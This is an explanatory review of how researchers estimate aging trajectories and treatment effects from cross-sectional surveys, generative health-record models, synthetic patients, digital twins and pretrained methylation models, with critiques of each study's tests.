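Researchers who have only cross-sectional data must add an assumption to model change. Health planners have done this for years. To estimate the effect of a national program of heart checks, for example, they simulate the weight, blood pressure and cholesterol of thousands of imaginary people from age 40 onward, a method called microsimulation. If they have surveys of different people at each age but no repeated measurements, they usually assume rank stability, meaning that someone whose cholesterol is higher than that of 80% of their peers at 40 will have higher cholesterol than 80% of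 their peers at every later age.

*Modelling multiple disease risk factors for microsimulation studies* (Church and Jackson, 2026) describes a way to simulate how people change with age using survey data. The planner generates imaginary 40-year-olds from the data and notes how each person's value ranks in the group. The planner then generates a separate group of 44-year-olds from the survey data for that age and gives each original person the value with the same rank in the new group. Repeating this for every four years of age produces a life history for each person. The simulated population would match the surveys at every age whether or not real people keep their ranks, so the match is not evidence that they do.

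Church and Jackson therefore tested rank stability on people whose real histories were known. The English Longitudinal Study of Ageing had measured 4,637 people more than once, four years apart. The researchers removed the links between each person's earlier and later readings, used rank stability to predict the later ones, and then restored the links to check the predictions. For systolic blood pressure, the typical error was 16.6 points, compared with at least 20.2 for models trained on longitudinal data, with the links intact. For body mass index, the error was 2.2, compared with at least 2.9 for the models.

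Taken at face value, this means that cross-sectional data plus one assumption beat the real thing. But the comparison is less fair than it looks. The models trained on longitudinal data are built to make random draws, because a realistic population needs variety, and Church and Jackson themselves warn that this way of scoring errors penalizes random draws. The size of the penalty can be worked out for the marker in the earlier example, with standard deviation s and correlation r:

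- Keeping everyone's rank gives a typical error of s × √(2(1 − r)).
- Random draws from a perfectly correct model give s × √(2(1 − r²)).
- The same correct model's best single prediction gives s × √(1 − r²).

With s = 5 and r = 0.5, these errors are 5.0 for rank stability, 6.1 for random draws from the correct model and 4.3 for that model's best prediction. For any r between 0 and 1, rank stability has a smaller error than the random draws and a larger error than the best prediction. It would therefore have come out ahead in this test even if ranks were very unstable. If this accounts for the blood pressure result, the ratio of the two errors implies a correlation of only about 0.5 over four years. Some of that instability is probably day-to-day variation in blood pressure.

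Church and Jackson conclude that repeated surveys can be an acceptable substitute for longitudinal data in microsimulation. That seems right for a planner who wants to know how many 60-year-olds will have high cholesterol, but it doesn't follow that the method can predict which 40-year-olds will have it at 60. Deaths also undermine the assumption that people keep their rank, because a person's rank rises when people above her die, even if her own reading stays the same.

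### Assuming the least movement

Optimal transport extends much the same idea to thousands of measurements at once. It selects the way of turning one group of data points into another that requires the least total movement. In the example of the marker that rises from 50 to 60, the average squared change is 100 if people keep their rank and 150 if the decade reshuffles them, so optimal transport selects rank-keeping. That result follows from the rule of minimizing movement, not from evidence that people really keep their rank.

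Gupta, Haider and Liò (2026), in *Trajectory Inference of Human Aging from Cross-Sectional DNA Methylation Data*, used a more flexible version to reconstruct methylation change across a whole lifetime:

1. They took 12,439 public samples of blood, brain, saliva and other tissues from people aged 0 to 80, and kept the 2,000 DNA sites most strongly associated with age.
2. They trained a neural network to compress each sample into 16 numbers and to rebuild the original from them. An extra penalty during training forced the 16 numbers to predict age, so that samples lined up roughly from young to old.
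3. They sorted the samples into four age bins (0–20, 21–40, 41–60 and 61–80) and treated these as four snapshots of one moving population.
4. They trained further networks to find the flow that carries each snapshot into the next with the least effort.
5. They turned the average path back into methylation values, which gave an 80-year curve for every site.

The mathematics of the fourth step shows where the assumptions enter. Let p be the density of people at each point in the 16-number space, b the speed and direction in which they move, σ the amount of random spreading, and g a growth rate that adds or removes people. The method minimizes the population's total of

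½|b|² + ½αg²

over the whole period, where α sets the cost of adding or removing people. The flow must also obey

∂p/∂t = −∇·(pb) + ½σ²∇²p + gp

and must match the observed snapshots. On the right-hand side, the first term moves people along, the second spreads them out at random, and the third changes how many there are. Without the growth term, the method would have to carry every 50-year-old to somewhere among the 70-year-olds, including those who die on the way.

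Gupta and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one age bin at a time and predicting it from the others. They measured the error as the average distance the predicted samples would have to move to match the real ones.

| Age bin left out | Error with growth term | Error without growth term |
|---|---|---|
| 21–40 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| 41–60 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| 61–80 | 3.82 | 6.77 |

The growth term greatly improves the prediction for the oldest bin and slightly worsens the one for the youngest. A correction for deaths would be expected to produce this pattern, but the term may be correcting for something else, since deaths remove people, whereas the fitted growth rate surges late in life. Gupta and colleagues think the surge reflects random methylation errors that make older people more varied. The term would also absorb any differences between bins in the tissues sampled.

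More importantly, all of these tests compare a predicted group with a real group of different people. Gupta and colleagues did not check any predicted path against repeated measurements of the same person. Their curves for individual sites fit the raw data well, but those data were also cross-sectional. A model in which everyone's rank within the group changed every decade could have passed the same test. The repeated samples from the Tuscan study would allow a much better test. Researchers could predict each person's later samples from the first and see whether the model does better than adding the average change to the first sample.

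### Theories of how aging works

A biological theory could supply better assumptions than a preference for short paths. One candidate is the saturated-removal model, which Omer Karin, Uri Alon and colleagues put forward in *Senescent cell turnover slows with age providing an explanation for the Gompertz law* (2019). It concerns damage such as senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and promote inflammation. The body produces more of this damage each year but has a limited capacity to remove it, like a city that produces more garbage every year and never buys another truck. In symbols, the amount of damage X at age t changes according to

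dX/dt = ηt − βX/(κ + X) + noise

where ηt is production, which grows with age, β is the maximum rate of removal, and κ is the amount of damage at which removal runs at half its maximum. Death comes when X crosses a threshold.

Without the noise, damage settles at the level where removal equals production. If u = ηt/β is the share of removal capacity in use, that level is X = κ × u/(1 − u). Damage equals κ when half the capacity is in use, 4κ at 80% and 9κ at 90%, so it builds up slowly for decades and then very fast. With the noise and the threshold added, the model's death rates rise roughly exponentially with age, as human death rates do over most of adult life.

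Fitting the death rates is only weak evidence for the theory, because other theories of aging produce the same curve. The model's more distinctive prediction is that a chance increase in an individual's damage should take longer and longer to fade as removal approaches its limit. Testing this requires either repeated measurements of the same individuals or an experiment that adds damage and times its removal. Karin and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in mice, and found that senescent cells had a half-life of days in young animals and weeks in old ones.

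If a theory like this held up in people, single measurements would become more informative, because it would connect differences between people at one age to changes within each person over time. An AI researcher might contribute a lot by inventing such theories and finding the cheapest measurement that would distinguish between two of them.

### A limit on what models can add

A result in information theory called the data-processing inequality makes the general point precise. Let W be some unknown fact about the world, such as the correlation r. Let D be the data used to train a model, A the assumptions built into it, and S any samples that the model generates. If the model has no other contact with the world, then

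I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D, A)

where I(W; S) is the amount that S reveals about W. In plain words, samples from a model carry no more information about the world than its training data and assumptions do.

In the marker example, single measurements carry no information about r. A model trained on them could generate a billion artificial life histories, but any information about r in those histories would come from the model's assumptions. If its designers had assumed rank stability, every history would show r = 1. A second model trained on those histories would estimate r = 1 with great confidence, and no one could detect the mistake from the artificial data.

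Artificial data can still be useful, because the inequality limits the amount of information, not how easily a computer can use it. A model may bring out patterns that people had overlooked in the original data. AlphaFold became more accurate after training partly on its own predictions, but the extra protein sequences behind those predictions were real.

D can also be enlarged. A model pretrained on other methylation data starts with more information, and so does Delphi-2M, which generates artificial disease histories after training on real ones. An AI system doing research also enlarges D if it recalls an obscure study with two blood samples per person and uses it to estimate r. The inequality rules out only that a larger model could recover r from data that don't depend on r.

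### What a second measurement adds

The Tuscan study gives the most direct evidence on whether repeated measurements of aging clocks are worth having. Kuo and colleagues calculated seven methylation clocks for 699 adults aged 21 to 95 at the first visit, then tested whether each clock's first reading and rate of change predicted death, adjusting for age, sex and place of residence. The first reading alone predicted death for six of the seven clocks, while the rate of change alone did so for only two. When they included both, each standard deviation increase in the rate of change was associated with a 13% to 23% higher death rate for five clocks.

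People with high first readings tended to change more slowly afterward, so the change became more informative once the first reading was taken into account. This pattern is partly due to chance. If a first reading is too high by accident, the next one will probably be closer to the truth, and the person will seem to have aged slowly.

It is less clear that the speed of change matters in its own right. The change is the last reading minus the first, so a model that contains the first reading and the change has the same information as one that contains the first and last readings. The finding could mean only that a recent reading is a better guide than an old one, or even that two noisy readings are better than one. Kuo and colleagues repeated the analysis with versions of the clocks designed to reduce technical noise and got very similar results, which counts against noise as the whole explanation.

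Another weakness of the study is that Kuo and colleagues counted deaths from the first visit, even though people had to survive to a second blood sample to be included. The improvement in prediction was also real but modest for a second sample taken many years after the first. Including both the first reading and the change widened the average gap in predicted 20-year risk between those who died and those who survived by 1.7 percentage points for one clock and 2.7 for another.

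The repeated samples showed, as single ones could not, that the five clocks that give an age in years advanced by less than a year per calendar year on average, from 0.66 for the slowest to 0.96 for the fastest. Kuo and colleagues call this puzzling. Differences between generations might contribute, as in the example where a survey showed the wrong slope, and so might the absence of people who died before their second sample. In *Longitudinal trajectories, correlations and mortality associations of nine biological ages*, Li, Ploner and colleagues (2020) analyzed 3,973 repeated measurements from 845 Swedes over 20 years. They found that biological ages based on how well the body functions began to rise faster at around 70.

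But even good longitudinal data can't identify what to treat. One of the Tuscan clocks includes estimates of several blood proteins, and increases in four of them, including C-reactive protein (CRP), cystatin C and GDF-15, predicted death. To test whether such proteins shorten life, *A generator-matrix model quantifies the limited contribution of measured biomarkers* used inherited gene variants that raise or lower a protein from birth. Because people don't choose their genes, this works somewhat like a randomized experiment. The paper found that markers of inflammation, kidney function and growth signaling, including CRP and cystatin C, had no detectable effect on lifespan, and it cites another genetic study that found the same for CRP and GDF-15. These proteins seem to be consequences of decline, so lowering them would probably not help.

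Repeated measurements also need enough time between them. Suppose people's true rates of aging have a standard deviation of 0.2 years per year, and each clock reading has a random error of 2 years. Over two years, the real differences between people amount to 0.4 years, while the combined error of two readings is about 2.8 years, so only about 2% of the variation in measured change is real. Over fifteen years, the real differences grow to 3 years while the error stays the same, and the real share rises to about 53%. A more precise clock would shorten the time needed, and better AI could plausibly help build one.

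In *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Biological Age and its Longitudinal Drivers*, Dunbayeva, Li and colleagues (2025) used records of 5,033 people who attended the Human Phenotype Project, a health study, in both 2019–2020 and 2021–2022. They calculated how fast each person's cholesterol, blood pressure, weight and other measurements had changed between the two visits, which were about two years apart. Then they trained a model on the first visit's measurements and these rates of change, and tested it on the second visit's measurements. The model explained about 50% of the variation in age at the second visit, compared with 11% to 13% without the rates. They conclude that a person's health trajectory is a key determinant of biological age.

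The test is circular, though, so the result doesn't support that conclusion. The rates of change are calculated using the second visit, so the model already had information from that visit during training. The same people also appear in both training and testing, with exactly the same rates of change. A set of these rates, calculated to several decimal places, is nearly unique to each person. A model can learn that the person whose cholesterol rose by a particular amount is 54, then do well on data from two years later by matching that amount and predicting about 54 again. Some of the improvement may be real, but this design can't show how much.

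Another problem is that the model predicts only calendar age, and the study includes no later illnesses or deaths that could show whether the people who changed quickly were less healthy. Larger models did not help in this study. Every neural network that Dunbayeva and colleagues tried predicted age at the second visit less accurately than guessing the average age for everyone would have.

A fair test would be to calculate the rates of change from the first few visits, train the model on some participants, and use it to predict which of the others later fall ill. The Human Phenotype Project should eventually be able to run this test, because it plans to see its participants every two years for 25 years.

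## Tests of artificial health histories and simulated patients

Hospital, cancer and death records follow the same people for decades, so a model trained on them can learn how individuals change over time rather than inferring it from single measurements. The model can then generate a million new histories in the same format without waiting decades for new data. How far these artificial histories can replace missing follow-up depends on the research question.

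### How Delphi-2M writes a life

The language models behind chatbots learn to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to medical records. Each token in its model, Delphi-2M, is a diagnosis, such as type 2 diabetes, paired with the person's age when they first received it. The model predicts 1,256 diagnoses and death. It also takes sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking as inputs, but does not predict them.

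In a medical history it matters whether two diagnoses came a week or twenty years apart. Shmatko and colleagues therefore replaced the usual code for a token's position in the sequence with a code for the person's age, built from sine and cosine waves. They also made the model predict when the next event will come. For every possible event i it gives a rate λᵢ, and the events then compete, each with its own random waiting time. The one with the shortest wait happens next, so that

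P(next event is j) = λⱼ / Σλᵢ

and the average wait for the next event is 1/Σλᵢ.

Suppose only three things could happen to Ana after 60: diabetes at a rate of 0.010 a year, a stroke at 0.004 and death at 0.006. The rates add up to 0.020, so the chance that a stroke comes first is 20%, and the average wait for the first event is 50 years. With more than a thousand possible diagnoses, real waits are much shorter. To simulate her future, the computer draws a random waiting time for each event, keeps the shortest, adds that event to her history and recalculates all the rates. If diabetes comes first, at 66, her stroke rate will probably be higher from then on. Repeating this until the shortest wait is for death gives one possible life, and starting again from 60 gives a different one.

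The rates stay constant between tokens, which is reasonable only over short gaps. Because healthy young people can go decades without a diagnosis, Shmatko and colleagues added "no event" tokens to the records, one every five years on average, so that the model updates its rates as people get older.

### How closely the simulated lives match real ones

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and tested it on the remaining 100,639. Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to someone who went on to develop a disease than to someone of the same sex and similar age who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

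Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 across diseases. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because many diagnoses closely follow a related one. When the model predicted from records at least ten years old, the average fell to 0.70, which is still useful. It predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores that doctors use. For diabetes, its predictions from a person's whole record of diagnoses were less accurate than those from HbA1c, a single blood test of average blood sugar.

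The researchers then applied Delphi-2M, unchanged, to 1.93 million people in Denmark. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test in Britain. Much of what the model learned therefore also holds in a country with a different health system.

Some of it, however, reflects how UK Biobank collected its data. Not every participant has every kind of record, and for diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicts rates about ten times as high in people who already have some other hospital record. Part of that difference is real, since sick people go to hospital, but part only reflects whose hospital records reached the database. The data also have survivor selection, because people had to live to middle age to join UK Biobank and earlier deaths are therefore missing.

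Shmatko and colleagues also tested whole simulated futures. They took about 63,600 people with records from before and after their 60th birthday, simulated one future for each from the earlier records, and compared it with what happened. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions based on age and sex alone. After 20 years, less than 14% were correct, and a full medical history added very little to predictions based on age and sex.

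This is a harsh test, because each future was a single random draw, and even a perfect model's draws would often be wrong. The simulations were much more accurate for groups. Simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones, as did the differences between smokers and non-smokers. A health service could use such results to plan hospital beds, but Ana could learn little from them about whether to expect a stroke at 73. Shmatko and colleagues stopped the simulations at age 80 because UK Biobank has few records beyond it, so the simulations omit the years when most of the outcomes that interest aging researchers occur.

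### Why a bigger model did not help

The "2M" in the name stands for roughly 2 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Chatbots have many thousands of times as many. Shmatko and colleagues tried a range of sizes and found that the best models for this dataset had around 2 million parameters.

A model with more parameters can represent subtler patterns, but it needs enough data to tell them from coincidences. If three of the four people with a rare pair of diseases later broke a hip, a large model may treat the pair as a warning sign and be wrong about the next four people who have it. A larger model is more prone to this mistake, which more records would correct.

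*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* puts numbers on this trade-off. In that 2025 study of health-record models, the best model size N and the best amount of training data D grew with computing power C as

N ∝ C^0.34 and D ∝ C^0.69.

With ten times the computing power, the best model is 2.2 times as large and uses 4.9 times as much data. Doubling the model's size therefore requires about four times as much data, so a developer with enough computing power but too few records can't scale up a model this way.

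*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 115 billion medical events. Their predictions improved steadily as model and dataset grew together. The records came from 118 million patients in 310 health systems, according to *TWICE* (2026), a paper on simulating intensive-care patients. Merging hospital records adds people quickly, but it can't extend anyone's history beyond what hospitals recorded. A study of how health at 40 affects health at 80 still depends on people with records at both ages.

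The amount of data on each person probably matters too. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) trained a model called HealthFormer on only about 15,000 participants in the Human Phenotype Project. The model kept improving as they increased its size to 139 million parameters, the largest they tried, probably because each participant contributed far more than a list of diagnoses. The data cover 667 measurements, including sleep recordings, body scans and continuous glucose readings.

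A better-designed model can also learn more from the same records. Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records*, built EHRFlow, which treats a patient's health as a point that moves continuously between visits. They compared it with models of similar size and the same general type as Delphi-2M, on forecasts from three months to three years ahead. In British general-practice records, the medical code that doctors recorded was among EHRFlow's top five predictions 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the best of the older designs. In records from Stanford the gap was much smaller, at 30% and 26%. The optimum of 2 million parameters therefore applies to one design on one dataset, and an AI researcher might well find designs that learn more from UK Biobank than Delphi-2M did.

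### Training on artificial records

Shmatko and colleagues trained a second model entirely on histories that Delphi-2M had generated. It reached an average AUC of 0.74 on real people, almost as good as the original. The artificial histories could contain no more information about human disease than Delphi-2M's own data and assumptions, by the data-processing inequality. However, a hospital might be able to share such records when privacy law stops it from sharing real ones.

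Ballyk, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records*, generated artificial patients from a small study of 421 people with chronic kidney disease. Doctors had measured these people's kidney function every six months for three years. The researchers added random noise during training, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one patient can influence the result. Kidney specialists who judged a mixture of real and artificial patients rated the two about equally.

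Realistic artificial histories can still reveal private information about the patients a model was trained on. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) point out in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* that a model can have a good average privacy score even if it has memorized a few patients' records. To test a way of detecting this, they deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, each with a random label attached. The model reproduced nearly all the labels, and when given enough of a training patient's record, it continued the record almost perfectly. A normally trained model should leak much less, and Delphi-2M's artificial histories were no closer to its training participants' histories than to other people's.

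Artificial records can also supplement real ones. In *CEHR-XGPT*, Pang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on the records of about 2.6 million patients of a New York hospital system and used it to produce records for 3.7 million artificial patients. They trained simple risk models on real records, artificial records or both, and tested them on real patients. The table gives the AUC.

| Prediction | Real records | Artificial records | Both |
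|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days, heart failure | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.645 |
| Hospital stay within two years | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.777 |
| Stroke within a year, irregular heartbeat | 0.705 | 0.707 | 0.712 |
| Bypass surgery within a year, heart disease | 0.848 | 0.829 | 0.850 |

Adding artificial records raised the AUC in all four tasks, but only the gain for hospital stays is clearly larger than chance variation. Performance fell slightly for readmission and bypass surgery on a second measure, which gives more weight to finding the few patients who have the event. Where the artificial records helped, they may have passed on patterns that the generator had learned from the rest of its 2.6 million patients, which would be an indirect form of transfer learning.

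Long sequences were harder to reproduce. Pang and colleagues found that patients who had stayed on diabetes drugs continuously for three years made up 0.18% of the real records but only 0.11% of the artificial ones. For high blood pressure, the match was much closer, at 0.45% and 0.41%. Three years is short by the standards of aging, so the same check would be worth running over ten or twenty years.

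A generator can also balance a dataset by producing extra examples of a rare group, so that the group has more influence on a model trained on the data. This works if the generator was trained on enough real examples of that group. Delphi-2M could generate health histories for a million 95-year-olds, but they would mostly be guesses based on the health of younger people.

### From the natural course to the effect of a drug

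Delphi-2M's records don't include drugs, and Shmatko and colleagues caution against treating the patterns it found as causes that a doctor could act on. Other models do include treatments, so a researcher can add a prescription to a patient's record, generate the patient's future with and without it, and compare the two. *TWICE* classes this as a form of g-computation, an established way of estimating treatment effects from records. The method gives the right answer only if the records contain everything that affected both who received the treatment and how they fared.

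A model trained on health records can mistake a helpful drug for a harmful one if doctors prescribe it mostly to people at high risk. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of stroke by a quarter. Of 1,000 people, half have a 20% risk of stroke over ten years without the drug, and half have a 4% risk. Doctors prescribe it to 80% of the high-risk people and 10% of the others. Of the 450 people who take it, about 62 have a stroke, or 13.7%. Of the 550 who don't, 38 have one, or 6.9%. If nothing in the records separates the two risk groups, a model will learn that the drug doubles the risk of stroke, and more records of the same kind will only make that wrong estimate more precise.

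HealthFormer generally did better than in this example. For 41 results from published trials, Lutsker and colleagues generated artificial participants who resembled the real ones and added the treatment to their records. HealthFormer predicted the direction of the change correctly in all 41 cases, and the size of the predicted change fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 30. The table shows two of the closest predictions and three of the worst.

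| Treatment and measurement | Change in the trial | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, blood pressure | −7.5% | −7.9% |
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | −18.6% | −18.1% |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | −46% | −24.7% |
| High-dose semaglutide, body weight | −14.9% | −8.3% |
| Ramipril, blood pressure | −2.4% | −10.1% |

Getting the direction right is not very impressive, because these treatments are known to work and always predicting improvement would have scored about as well. Getting the size right so often is more impressive, though it probably helps that the data include some people's cholesterol or blood pressure both before and after they started a drug. Lutsker and colleagues think HealthFormer underestimated the effects of the strongest drugs mainly because few people in its training data changed as much as the trial participants did. If so, a model of this kind would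 also underestimate an unusually effective aging drug, which is the kind most worth finding.

HealthFormer was also tested on a nutrition trial with 200 participants, where it predicted how each person's measurements would change over six months. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.64 with the real changes across the main measurements when it was given glucose readings, food diaries and clinic results from those six months. With only the measurements taken at the start, the correlation was 0.39.

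All these results concern measurements such as cholesterol, not strokes or deaths, and most of the treatments were already in the training data. Lutsker and colleagues do not present the model as a way of establishing cause and effect, and neither do Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues. The second group recovered the effect of a blood pressure drug to within about 2 points out of 20, but in artificial patients from a simulator that already contained the effect.

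For a drug that nobody in the records has taken, a researcher has to supply the effect. Lutsker and colleagues did this for CPAP, a breathing machine for people with sleep apnea, by entering it as a 75% drop in interrupted breathing. HealthFormer then predicted lower blood pressure and blood sugar. The same method could badly mislead someone studying aging. People with low levels of the inflammation marker CRP tend to live longer, so a model trained on their records would probably predict a longer life for anyone whose CRP a drug had lowered. However, the genetic evidence suggests that lowering CRP has no effect on lifespan. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of such simulators, points out that more realistic simulators also make it easier to produce histories that look plausible but are medically wrong.

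To answer the question properly, researchers need either data from people who took the drug or good evidence that it acts through a mechanism whose effect on the outcome was measured in earlier trials.

### Predicting trial results from general knowledge

Some of that evidence may lie outside health records, in papers on pharmacology and biology, and a general AI system can draw on those. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested this on 7,207 registered trials. Each system predicted the difference between the treated and comparison groups, once with the treatment named and once with it hidden. The score is

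skill = 1 − (squared error with the treatment named) / (squared error with it hidden)

so a system that gains nothing from knowing the treatment scores zero.

That control matters because a model can beat a trivial guess without learning anything about the drugs' effects. A model trained on earlier trials in the registry had about a fifth less error than a trivial guess, but its skill was −0.12, meaning that it did slightly worse when given the drug's name. It had learned which diseases and measurements tend to show large differences, whatever the treatment. Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable language model Koyun tested, scored 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.31. Two less capable language models scored 0.08 each. Because of random variation in the trials, even a perfect predictor would score only about 0.82.

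This is close to the test of Amodei's question described earlier, in which AI systems of different ability predict the results of completed trials. The more capable system did better, which favors his view. The scores may understate what the models have learned about treatments, because a language model could still infer a hidden drug's class from the rest of the trial's description 45% of the time. But some of the results may have been in the models' training data. On 217 comparisons too recent to have been included, one of the weaker models scored 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, so memory could explain anywhere from none to all of its earlier score.

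A skill of 0.20 could already help decide which drugs to test first, but it is far too low to replace a trial. Predictions for the first drug of a new kind would also draw on less published evidence.

### Digital twins in clinical trials

In drug development, a digital twin is usually a prediction of how a particular trial participant would fare without the new drug. It has to predict only the natural course of a disease, which models do much better than predicting treatment effects. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) sorts the uses of digital twins by how much of a trial's data comes from a model.

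The most cautious use of simulated patients keeps the randomly chosen control group. Before the trial, statisticians train a model on past patients. The model predicts each participant's outcome from measurements taken at the start, and the final analysis adjusts for that prediction. In an Alzheimer's trial, for example, some people would decline faster than others with or without the drug, and one group may by chance contain more of them. Adjusting for the predictions removes some of that chance difference. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes within each group, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by about 1 − ρ².

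Yang cites a reanalysis of AWARE, an Alzheimer's trial, in which digital twins reduced the unexplained variance by about 9–15%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.30 to 0.39 between predicted and actual outcomes. With that reduction, a trial with 500 treated people and 500 controls could keep the treated group at 500 and cut the controls to between 370 and 417 without losing precision. With a correlation of 0.7, it would need only about 170 controls. A model that predicts badly adds little precision, but it doesn't bias the result, because treatment is assigned at random.

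The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, accepts this use. Its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) allows the method in the main analysis of mid- and late-stage randomized trials. A company may also use the method to justify planning a smaller trial, provided that it accounts for uncertainty in the predictions and still enrolls enough people for the trial's other purposes. The opinion does not endorse a particular prediction model, and it covers only outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a memory score, so it does not apply to trials that count strokes or deaths.

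FDA guidance from 2023 supports adjusting for characteristics measured at the start of a trial, and Unlearn, the company behind PROCOVA, says the agency has given it positive feedback. According to Yang, later documents from the two regulators describe how to judge whether an AI model is credible enough for a given use, without endorsing any use of digital twins.

A bolder use drops the control group and compares treated people only with predictions of how they would have fared without treatment. Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* that this is a valuable option for trials without a control group, which can be more practical and ethical to run, though they accept that such trials lack the gold-standard evidence of randomized ones. But any error in the predictions carries over into the estimated effect. Suppose a model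 predicts that 10% of participants would have a stroke without the drug, but better care has since lowered the true figure to 8%. A drug that does nothing will then seem to prevent a fifth of strokes. Yang notes that without a control group, the trial's own data can't reveal the error.

Aging trials are especially vulnerable to this problem. A model that predicts twenty years of untreated life would ideally be trained on data from people followed for twenty years, who must have entered the study at least twenty years ago and received the medical care of that time. A randomized control group lives through the same years as the treated group, so changes in medical care affect both.

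Neither use shortens T, the years of follow-up in each round of research. Digital twins reduce the number of people a trial needs, which lowers its cost and shortens recruitment. But even if a model could predict exactly when each participant would have a stroke without the drug, so that the trial needed no control group, researchers would still have to wait to see whether the drug delayed or prevented those strokes.

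Yang describes another use, in which, partway through a trial, a model predicts the rest of each participant's results from those so far, including the results of people on the drug. A company might use this to decide early whether to plan the next trial. But if the drug is new, none of the earlier patients the model learned from took it, so the prediction depends on an assumption about whether the drug's benefit lasts, fades or turns into harm after ten years. Yang calls such forecasts "scenarios, not data".

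Risk predictions could also shorten a trial by picking out people likely to have a stroke soon. Researchers would then see outcomes within a few years, but only in people already close to illness, and the drug might work differently in healthy 50-year-olds.

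## Tests of models pretrained on other biological data

Delphi-2M learned about disease histories from other disease histories. Researchers who study the molecules of aging have far fewer repeated measurements. But they do have hundreds of thousands of single samples, measurements from 185 species of mammal, and gene readings from well over a hundred million individual cells. Transfer learning uses these data to make up for the shortage of repeated measurements.

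### When borrowed data help

Suppose researchers want to know how much a blood marker rises over ten years in people with a rare disease. A huge study of other people found an average rise of 10 points. Experience with other diseases suggests that patients' average rise usually differs from the general average by about 1 point. Individual rises vary much more, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

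If the researchers follow 25 patients, their own average will have a typical error of 10/√25, or 2 points. The borrowed figure has a typical error of 1 point, so they would need to follow 100 patients to match it. The best estimate combines the two, counting the borrowed figure as 100 patients and their own data as 25. Its typical error is 10/√125, or about 0.9 points.

In general, if σ is the variation between individuals and τ is the typical difference between the two groups, borrowed data are worth as much as data from σ²/τ² patients. The formula doesn't include the size of the huge study because, once a study is large enough to estimate its own average precisely, adding more people makes it no more useful for the rare disease. Data from a more similar group would be worth more, equivalent to 400 patients if τ were half a point.

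Now suppose that this disease, unlike the others, speeds up the marker, so that the true rise is 15 points. The combined estimate gives 80% of the weight to the wrong number and comes out at about 11. That is 4 points too low, an error twice the typical error of the researchers' own data. With their 25 patients, a standard statistical test would detect the discrepancy about 70% of the time. With four patients it would do so about 17% of the time, and with none the researchers would have no data that could reveal the error.

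Transfer therefore depends on whether the tasks share structure and whether the scarce data are good enough to reveal when the tasks don't. The data must also record the outcome the model is meant to predict. Researchers can use a thousand blood samples labeled with birth dates to check whether a pretrained model estimates age badly, but they need records of deaths to check whether it misjudges who will die.

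### Methylation and blood proteins

A methylation array measures hundreds of thousands of sites on the DNA, so a regression that predicts death has far more inputs than deaths to learn from. Foundation models reduce this problem by first learning how the sites vary together. During pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden readings in a sample from the others, which requires no ages, diagnoses or deaths. This produces a compact description of each sample. Researchers can then use a smaller set of people with known outcomes to find which parts of that description matter for health.

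In *CpGPT*, de Lima Camillo, Sehgal and colleagues (2024) pretrained such a model on more than 150,000 samples from over 2,000 datasets. Without further training, it can estimate values at sites an array failed to measure and convert readings from one type of array to another. This helps aging research by letting researchers combine old and new samples. The paper also reports the best results to date for predicting death and calendar age.

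For *MethylGPT*, Ying, Song and colleagues (2024) collected 226,555 human methylation profiles and kept 154,063 after removing duplicates and poor-quality samples. To adapt their model to predict death and 60 diseases, they used 18,859 samples from Generation Scotland, a large family health study. That is 27 times the number of people in the Tuscan study, so it barely tests what pretraining can do when outcomes are scarce. A better test would adapt the model with data from 300 people, then 1,000, then 3,000, and compare it each time with a regression trained on the same people.

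The mortality clock based on CpGPT is a Cox model, a standard linear method for relating measurements to death rates, according to *cpgptgrimage3*, its entry in the pyaging software library of aging clocks. The clock's inputs are a person's age, the estimates used by an earlier mortality clock called GrimAge2, and blood protein levels that CpGPT estimates from methylation. The link to death still comes from a regression on people who were followed until many of them died. Running the same regression with and without CpGPT's estimates on new people would measure how much they add.

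Simple regression already does fairly well. The usual score is the C-index, the probability that, of two people, the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. Guessing scores 0.5. *Integrative analysis of clinical and epigenetic biomarkers of mortality* describes regressions on methylation sites selected in one group of studies and tested in another. In the test group, they scored 0.72 for death from any cause and 0.77 for death from cardiovascular disease. Adding more sites did not always help, and the final model for death from any cause uses only 76. In Tuscany, Kuo and colleagues obtained 0.80 to 0.81 with the four best clocks, using both each clock's first reading and its change over time.

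These scores can't be ranked against one another. The Tuscan participants were aged 21 to 95 at the start, and it is easy to predict whether a 25-year-old or a 90-year-old will die first. A pretrained model tested on people close to one another in age could have a lower C-index and still be much better. Claims that a foundation model beats regression therefore mean little unless both were tested on the same people.

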